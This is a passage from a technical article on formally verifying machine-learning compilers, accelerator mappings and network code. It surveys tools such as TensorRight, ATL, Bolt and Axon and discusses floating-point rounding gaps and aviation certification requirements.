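- If it fails in exactly one dimension, the proof has to keep that dimension.

Each condition therefore forces the proof to keep at most one dimension. With two conditions, the proof can drop at least one of the three dimensions, and the smaller example still breaks the rule. The same argument reduces a failure in four or more dimensions to a failure in two. So if the solver finds no failure in one or two dimensions, there is no failure in any number of dimensions.

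Other rules read the same array at several positions. Deleting a dimension must not make two positions with different values coincide, so each pair of positions may force the proof to keep another dimension. For a rule that tests m conditions and reads one array at n positions, it is enough to check up to

m + n(n − 1)/2

dimensions, or one if the formula gives zero. Most rules are easier than this suggests. Of the 115 rules that TensorRight proved, 110 needed only one case, and 108 took less than a second.

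### The rules that TensorRight could not prove

The 115 rules are 66% of the total:

| Kind of rule | In XLA | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on each element | 56 | 45 |
| Exponentials, powers and similar functions | 10 | 1 |
| Sums and other reductions | 22 | 17 |
| Rules that depend on memory layout | 29 | 0 |
| Others | 58 | 52 |

The missing layout rules matter because mistakes about layout caused some of the silent bugs in torch.compile. Many of the missing rules involve "reshape", which can turn a table into a list by writing out its rows one after another. TensorRight's method treats a group of dimensions uniformly, whereas reshape mixes them together.

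TensorRight represents numbers as integers or exact reals, never as floating point. It proves that two sums are equal by showing that they add the same values, usually with a hint from the user about how the terms correspond. Such a proof ignores the order of addition, which can change the result in floating point. A compiler could therefore apply a proved rule correctly and still turn a 0 into a 1, as in the 2^24 example from the first section. Rules applied to integers avoid this problem unless a sum overflows.

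The proofs also cover only the rules as the researchers wrote them in TensorRight's own language. XLA applies its rules with handwritten C++ code, which could still contain mistakes.

Even so, the tool can help compiler developers write more general rules. A convolution can pad its own input and insert zeros between the input's elements, so a compiler can often delete a separate padding step and adjust the convolution's settings instead. XLA does this only in the easy cases. According to a comment in its source code, its developers chose not to work out the others.

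Suppose the padding step puts one zero between neighboring elements, turning (5, 6) into (5, 0, 6), and the convolution then spaces the elements two apart. The result is (5, 0, 0, 0, 6), with the original numbers four apart. In general, if the padding step inserts k zeros between neighbors and the convolution spaces elements d apart, the new spacing has to be d + d × k. Arora and colleagues worked out this rule and similar ones for padding at the edges, and TensorRight proved the generalized rewrite.

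### From a tensor program to loops

After the graph rewrites, a compiler has to turn operations on whole arrays into loops that read and write individual numbers. *A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) proves this step correct for a small language called ATL. An ATL program describes each element of an array by a formula. The compiler translates the program into C, and the Rocq proof assistant checks the proof.

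Programmers optimize an ATL program by rewriting it before compilation. Each rewrite is a theorem that the old and new programs give the same result. For example, a programmer might process ten numbers in blocks of four, so that each block fits in fast memory. Three blocks have room for 12 numbers, so the rewritten program pads the array to 12 and then truncates it to 10. If the program doubles each number, the C code looks roughly like this:

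```c
for (int i = 0; i < 3; i++)
  for (int j = 0; j < 4; j++)
    if (4*i + j < 10)
      out[4*i + j] = 2 * x[4*i + j];
```

The compiler generates no code for the truncation. The truncation is safe here because the "if" stops the loops from writing the last two numbers. If a program truncated real data instead of padding, the compiled code could write past the end of the array. The researchers had published the compiler two years earlier without a proof, and when they tried to prove it correct, they found an error in how it handled truncation. They fixed this with a type system that tracks padding and rejects unsafe programs.

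The theorem applies to ATL programs that pass the type system and whose array accesses stay in bounds. If such a program evaluates to an array t, running the compiled code puts the elements of t in the right places in memory. *A Verified Approach to High-Performance Tensor-Program Optimization* (Liu, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes the target language as a small part of C. It has loops, conditions, assignments and memory allocation, but no pointer arithmetic.

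The thesis also mentions in a footnote that the proof models floating-point numbers as mathematical reals. This makes it hard to join the proof to CompCert's. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 under Liu's definition of C but 0 in single precision under CompCert's. Each proof is correct for its own definition, but together they do not show that the machine code computes what the ATL program specifies.

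The difference disappears if every intermediate result is a whole number that the format can represent exactly. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 2^14 in size, so a sum of up to 1,024 such products stays within single precision's limit of 2^24 and is exact in any order. After quantization to 8 bits, the 27-term sums in the first section's convolution would be well within this limit. Someone would still have to prove formally that the two definitions of C agree in such cases, and the rounding after each sum would have to be handled separately.

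On common tasks such as blurring an image, ATL's code ran about as fast as code from Halide, an established compiler used in Adobe Photoshop. But the tests covered individual routines, such as matrix multiplication, rather than complete networks.

Liu's thesis also formalizes part of CuTe, Nvidia's notation for describing where the elements of an array sit in memory. For a table with three rows and two columns, strides of 1 and 3 put the element in row i, column j at position i + 3j, and strides of 2 and 1 put it at 2i + j. One of the torch.compile bugs described earlier came from confusing these two layouts. The thesis proves properties of some operations that combine and simplify layout descriptions.

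*A Mechanized Algebra of Verified Data Structures for Optimizing Sparse Tensor Programs* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) extends ATL to arrays that are mostly zeros. A program can store the row (0, 0, 7, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0) as two values, 7 and 3, and their positions, 2 and 6. A weighted sum over the row then needs two multiplications instead of eight. The main theorem establishes that the compressed form represents the original array, so a programmer can switch to that form with another proved rewrite. Leaving out the zeros never changes a sum over real numbers, but it can change a floating-point sum because zero times infinity is NaN. A sparse program might therefore hide an overflow that the original would have revealed.

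### Handing a layer to an accelerator

A compiler for an accelerator may replace a whole layer with a short list of commands, without generating any loops. The commands specify how large the arrays are, where they are stored and when to start. If the compiler gets one of these settings wrong, the accelerator may execute every command correctly and still return the wrong answer.

*Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Bolt, a system for proving that such commands compute the same thing as the original tensor program. The paper's hardest case is a linear layer, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus an offset, on FlexASR, an open-source accelerator for speech recognition. The tensor program uses five loops. The commands contain almost none, but they trigger 28 loops inside the accelerator,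 because it divides the work among parallel units and moves data between several memories.

Suppose the layer has 64 outputs and each of four units computes 16 of them. Output j of the tensor program is then output q of unit p, where

j = 16p + q.

A proof needs many relations like this one, for the weights and inputs as well as the outputs. Bolt's users find them in three steps:

1. They rewrite the tensor program until its loops line up with the accelerator's. Eighteen of the 28 hardware loops only move data, so ten remain to be matched. One rewrite, for example, splits a loop over 64 outputs into a loop over four units and another over 16 outputs. The whole alignment took 29 rewrites.
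2. They describe where the accelerator keeps each number in the tensor program. This took 11 sketches of the layout, which led to 31 relations for the solver to check.
3. Bolt combines the two versions into one program with 29 loops, nested up to seven deep. The users add further facts about counters and addresses, 25 in this case. A solver then checks that every relation holds when its loop starts and that each round preserves it.

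The last step resembles the loop check for the seL4 binary, but people have to supply many of the relations, whereas a program guessed most of them for seL4. Without the supplied relations, a general-purpose verifier could not solve even the smallest of Gaonkar and colleagues' problems within a day.

The solver also needs fixed sizes, and the time it takes rises quickly:

| Time steps | Inputs | Outputs | Result for the linear layer |
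|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | proved in 7 minutes |
| 8 | 32 | 32 | proved in 5 hours 6 minutes |
| 16 | 64 | 64 | no result after 6 hours |

Only the last row has the dimensions of the real hardware, so the proof for the linear layer covers scaled-down versions. They have the same loops and the same kinds of layout, so the proof is good evidence about the real accelerator, but it could miss an error that appears only with larger arrays. One of the Google compiler's bugs, for instance, appeared only when an array had more than 256 positions. Bolt did better on simpler operations. It proved three kinds of pooling correct at full size in five to seven minutes each, and one version of a convolution on another accelerator in just under six hours.

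FlexASR computes in its own number formats, including one called AdaptivFloat. Bolt treats each multiplication as an unknown function, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs, and doesn't model how these formats round. To make the two versions comparable, the user applies a rewrite that replaces an exact multiplication in the tensor program with a rounded one. The exact and rounded products are not equal in general, so the proof shows that the accelerator multiplies and adds the right numbers but doesn't limit the rounding error. Gaonkar and colleagues point out that an incorrect rewrite rule is the one way a user could make the proof unsound, and suggest checking the rules with a tool such as ATL.

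The proof also relies on a formal description of how the accelerator responds to each command. Showing that the circuit matches this description is a separate task. Gaonkar and colleagues mention a tool, TensorLift, that automatically extracts a similar description from the hardware design, but its developers have formally verified only parts of the result.

Engineers who can change the compiler itself may be able to avoid much of the manual work. Gaonkar and colleagues cite a 2025 project by Melchert and colleagues, who built a compiler for a family of reconfigurable accelerators and used translation validation on each of its steps. Their compiler provides information about its decisions, while Bolt must work without such information.

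### Two tools for Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's Trainium chips have separate engines for matrices, vectors and single numbers, which run at the same time. An engine that needs another engine's result has to wait for it. If it starts too early, it uses old data without reporting an error, and if it waits for the wrong thing, it may wait forever. These errors depend on timing, so tests can easily miss them.

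The engines coordinate through shared counters, which go up by one when an instruction finishes. In code without loops, the compiler can work out in advance which count to wait for. Loops make this harder. Suppose an inner loop runs three times on the first pass of an outer loop and four times on the second, and each round needs the result another engine produced two rounds earlier in the same pass. The fourth round of the second pass needs the result of that pass's second round, which is the other engine's fifth round overall (3 + 2), so the instruction waits until the counter reaches 5.

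The compiler cannot calculate this number in advance if the length of the loop depends on the input. A simple solution is to stop every engine at the end of every round and reset the counters. *A Barrier-Free Synchronization Algorithm for Multi-Engine AI Accelerators* (Sung, Shyamsunder and colleagues, 2026) instead presents an algorithm in which each engine calculates the right count while it runs. This made a set of typical routines 10% to 45% faster. A proof of about 15,000 lines, checked by the Lean proof assistant, shows that each instruction can start as soon as, but not before, the results it needs are ready.

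This result concerns only the order of instructions, so it avoids the problem with real numbers and holds for both floating point and integers. But the algorithm takes the list of dependencies as given, so if an earlier compiler step omits one, the engines will not wait for it.

Kothari, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Axon*, deal with an earlier step on the same chip. Axon searches for faster ways to write a calculation and uses a solver to check that each is equivalent. Language models, for instance, often scale a row of numbers and then multiply it by a matrix. Axon found that the scaling can come afterwards, so that one engine can do the multiplication while others work out the scale. If the row is (3, 5), the scale is 0.5 and the weights are 2 and 4, then

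(0.5 × 3) × 2 + (0.5 × 5) × 4 = 0.5 × (3 × 2 + 5 × 4) = 13.

With a scale such as 0.1, which floating point cannot represent exactly, the two sides may round differently. Axon also checks its choice of instructions. Trainium's matrix instruction takes its first input with rows and columns swapped, so Axon must insert a swap and confirm that the result is right. Some of the resulting programs were up to 19 times as fast as those from Amazon's compiler. Axon's programs still have to pass through that compiler to become machine code, so it remains in the trusted base.

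### Proofs about the software around the network

A neural network is usually one part of a larger program, and the property that matters is a property of the whole program. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, argues that developers should write such programs in languages that can also express and check proofs of that property.

In Komendantskaya's example, a network controls the braking of a car that follows another one. Let p be the distance between them, v the speed at which the gap is closing, and B the braking force the car can rely on, expressed as a deceleration. The car can stop in time if p is greater than v²/(2B). At 10 meters per second with a deceleration of 5, that is 10 meters. A proof that the cars never collide has three parts:

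1. The network satisfies a property of its raw numbers, such as commanding at least a certain amount of braking for certain inputs.
2. The property still holds after the program converts meters and seconds to the scaled numbers the network uses, and converts the answer back.
3. Any controller with this property keeps the cars apart.

A specialized verifier such as Marabou can prove the first part, and a general proof assistant suits the third. A language called Vehicle connects the two by giving both the same statement of the property. Without that shared statement, someone could prove the network safe for distances in one unit and the car safe for distances in another.

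Verifiers have bugs too, so researchers have made Marabou produce evidence that a smaller program can check. Much of this evidence consists of inequalities that cannot all be true. For example, x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2 have no common solution, because adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 4. Checking such a combination takes only simple arithmetic, even though finding it may take a long search. Desmartin and colleagues wrote such a checker in the theorem prover Imandra and proved it correct. The checker uses exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors of its own.

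This removes most of the verifier from the trusted base, but the proof still assumes exact real arithmetic, so rounding on the car's processor might leave the network's output just short of the required braking. A developer could allow for this by proving a slightly stronger property, if a separate analysis bounds the rounding error.

### Aviation's exact model descriptions

Aircraft developers have to trace flight software from its requirements to the binary. To do the same for a neural network, they need a description of the trained model that software engineers can implement without guessing.

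SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked together on a standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in early 2025. The draft puts a model description between training and implementation, and distinguishes two ways to implement it. In exact replication, the implementation follows the description faithfully. In approximate replication, its outputs may differ from the trained model's, but the developer must state by how much and show that the difference is acceptable.

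In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, asked developers to verify that converting and optimizing a trained model has not harmed the properties they established for it. This is more specific than the Pentagon's requirement to test "any changes" to an autonomous weapon.

An implementation can replicate a network exactly only if the network's description is precise enough. "Multiply the inputs by the weights and add the results" doesn't specify the order of addition, so two implementations could both follow it and produce different results. A complete description must also specify the number format and the rounding. The safety-related version of the ONNX exchange format is an attempt to provide a common language for such descriptions.

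A developer could also quantize the network first and then describe the quantized version. Exact replication would be much easier, because the order of integer additions doesn't change the result. The accuracy tests and any proofs would also have to use the quantized network.

ACETONE, which researchers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse presented in 2022, generates C code from a trained network. The code runs one operation after another on an ordinary processor and doesn't need a machine-learning library. For a layer with 50 inputs and 50 neurons, such code might look like this:

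```c
for (int i = 0; i < 50; i++) {
  float s = b[i];
  for (int j = 0; j < 50; j++)
    s = s + w[i][j] * x[j];
  y[i] = s > 0 ? s : 0;
}
```

Each sum starts with the offset and adds the products from left to right. The loops always run the same number of times, so engineers can calculate the longest time the program can take, a basic requirement for flight software. They can also compare the code with the layer's formula in a few minutes, which would be impossible with the output of a typical graph compiler.

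### Could a verified compiler handle this code?

CompCert should be able to compile code like this, which uses only loops, arrays and basic arithmetic. CompCert would also keep the additions in the order shown. Its guarantee requires that the program never read past the end of an array, and the fixed loop limits make this easier to show.

CompCert's proof would start from the C code, so engineers would still have to check that the generator had translated the model correctly. They could use a separate program for this, as Framatome does for its reactor software. Functions such as the exponential would need extra care, because they come from a library that the proof doesn't cover. A classifier that only has to pick the highest score can often avoid the exponential by leaving out its final softmax, which doesn't change the ranking.

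Size is the main obstacle. As a rough guide, assume a processor that runs at 1 GHz and takes four cycles for each multiplication and addition, ignoring the time to fetch the weights:

| Network | Multiplications | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six hidden layers of 50 neurons, with 5 inputs and 5 outputs | 13,000 | 0.05 milliseconds |
| The convolution from the first section | 28 million | 0.1 seconds |
| An image network with a billion multiplications | 1 billion | 4 seconds |
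| A language model with 7 billion weights, per token | 7 billion | 28 seconds |

The first network has the same size and shape as networks that researchers have studied for avoiding aircraft collisions, and it could run thousands of times a second. The image network would be too slow for steering, and the language model's weights alone would take up 28 gigabytes in single precision.

Most of this slowdown comes from giving up parallel hardware, and a smaller part comes from the difference in speed between CompCert's code and GCC's. An accelerator that performed ten trillion multiplications a second would run the image network in a tenth of a millisecond, 40,000 times as fast.

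Some of this speed is available without changing any result, because a processor can compute eight neurons side by side and still add each neuron's terms from left to right. The generator could also write each sum as four partial sums and specify that order in the model description, and CompCert would preserve it. But CompCert doesn't reorganize loops like this, so the generator would have to, and its output would become harder to review.

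The route through C is practical with existing tools for a small control network. A network that recognizes targets in camera images would probably need an accelerator, and its developers would have to prove that the commands sent to the accelerator were correct. Bolt's full-size proofs cover only a few operations on two research accelerators, and they leave out rounding.
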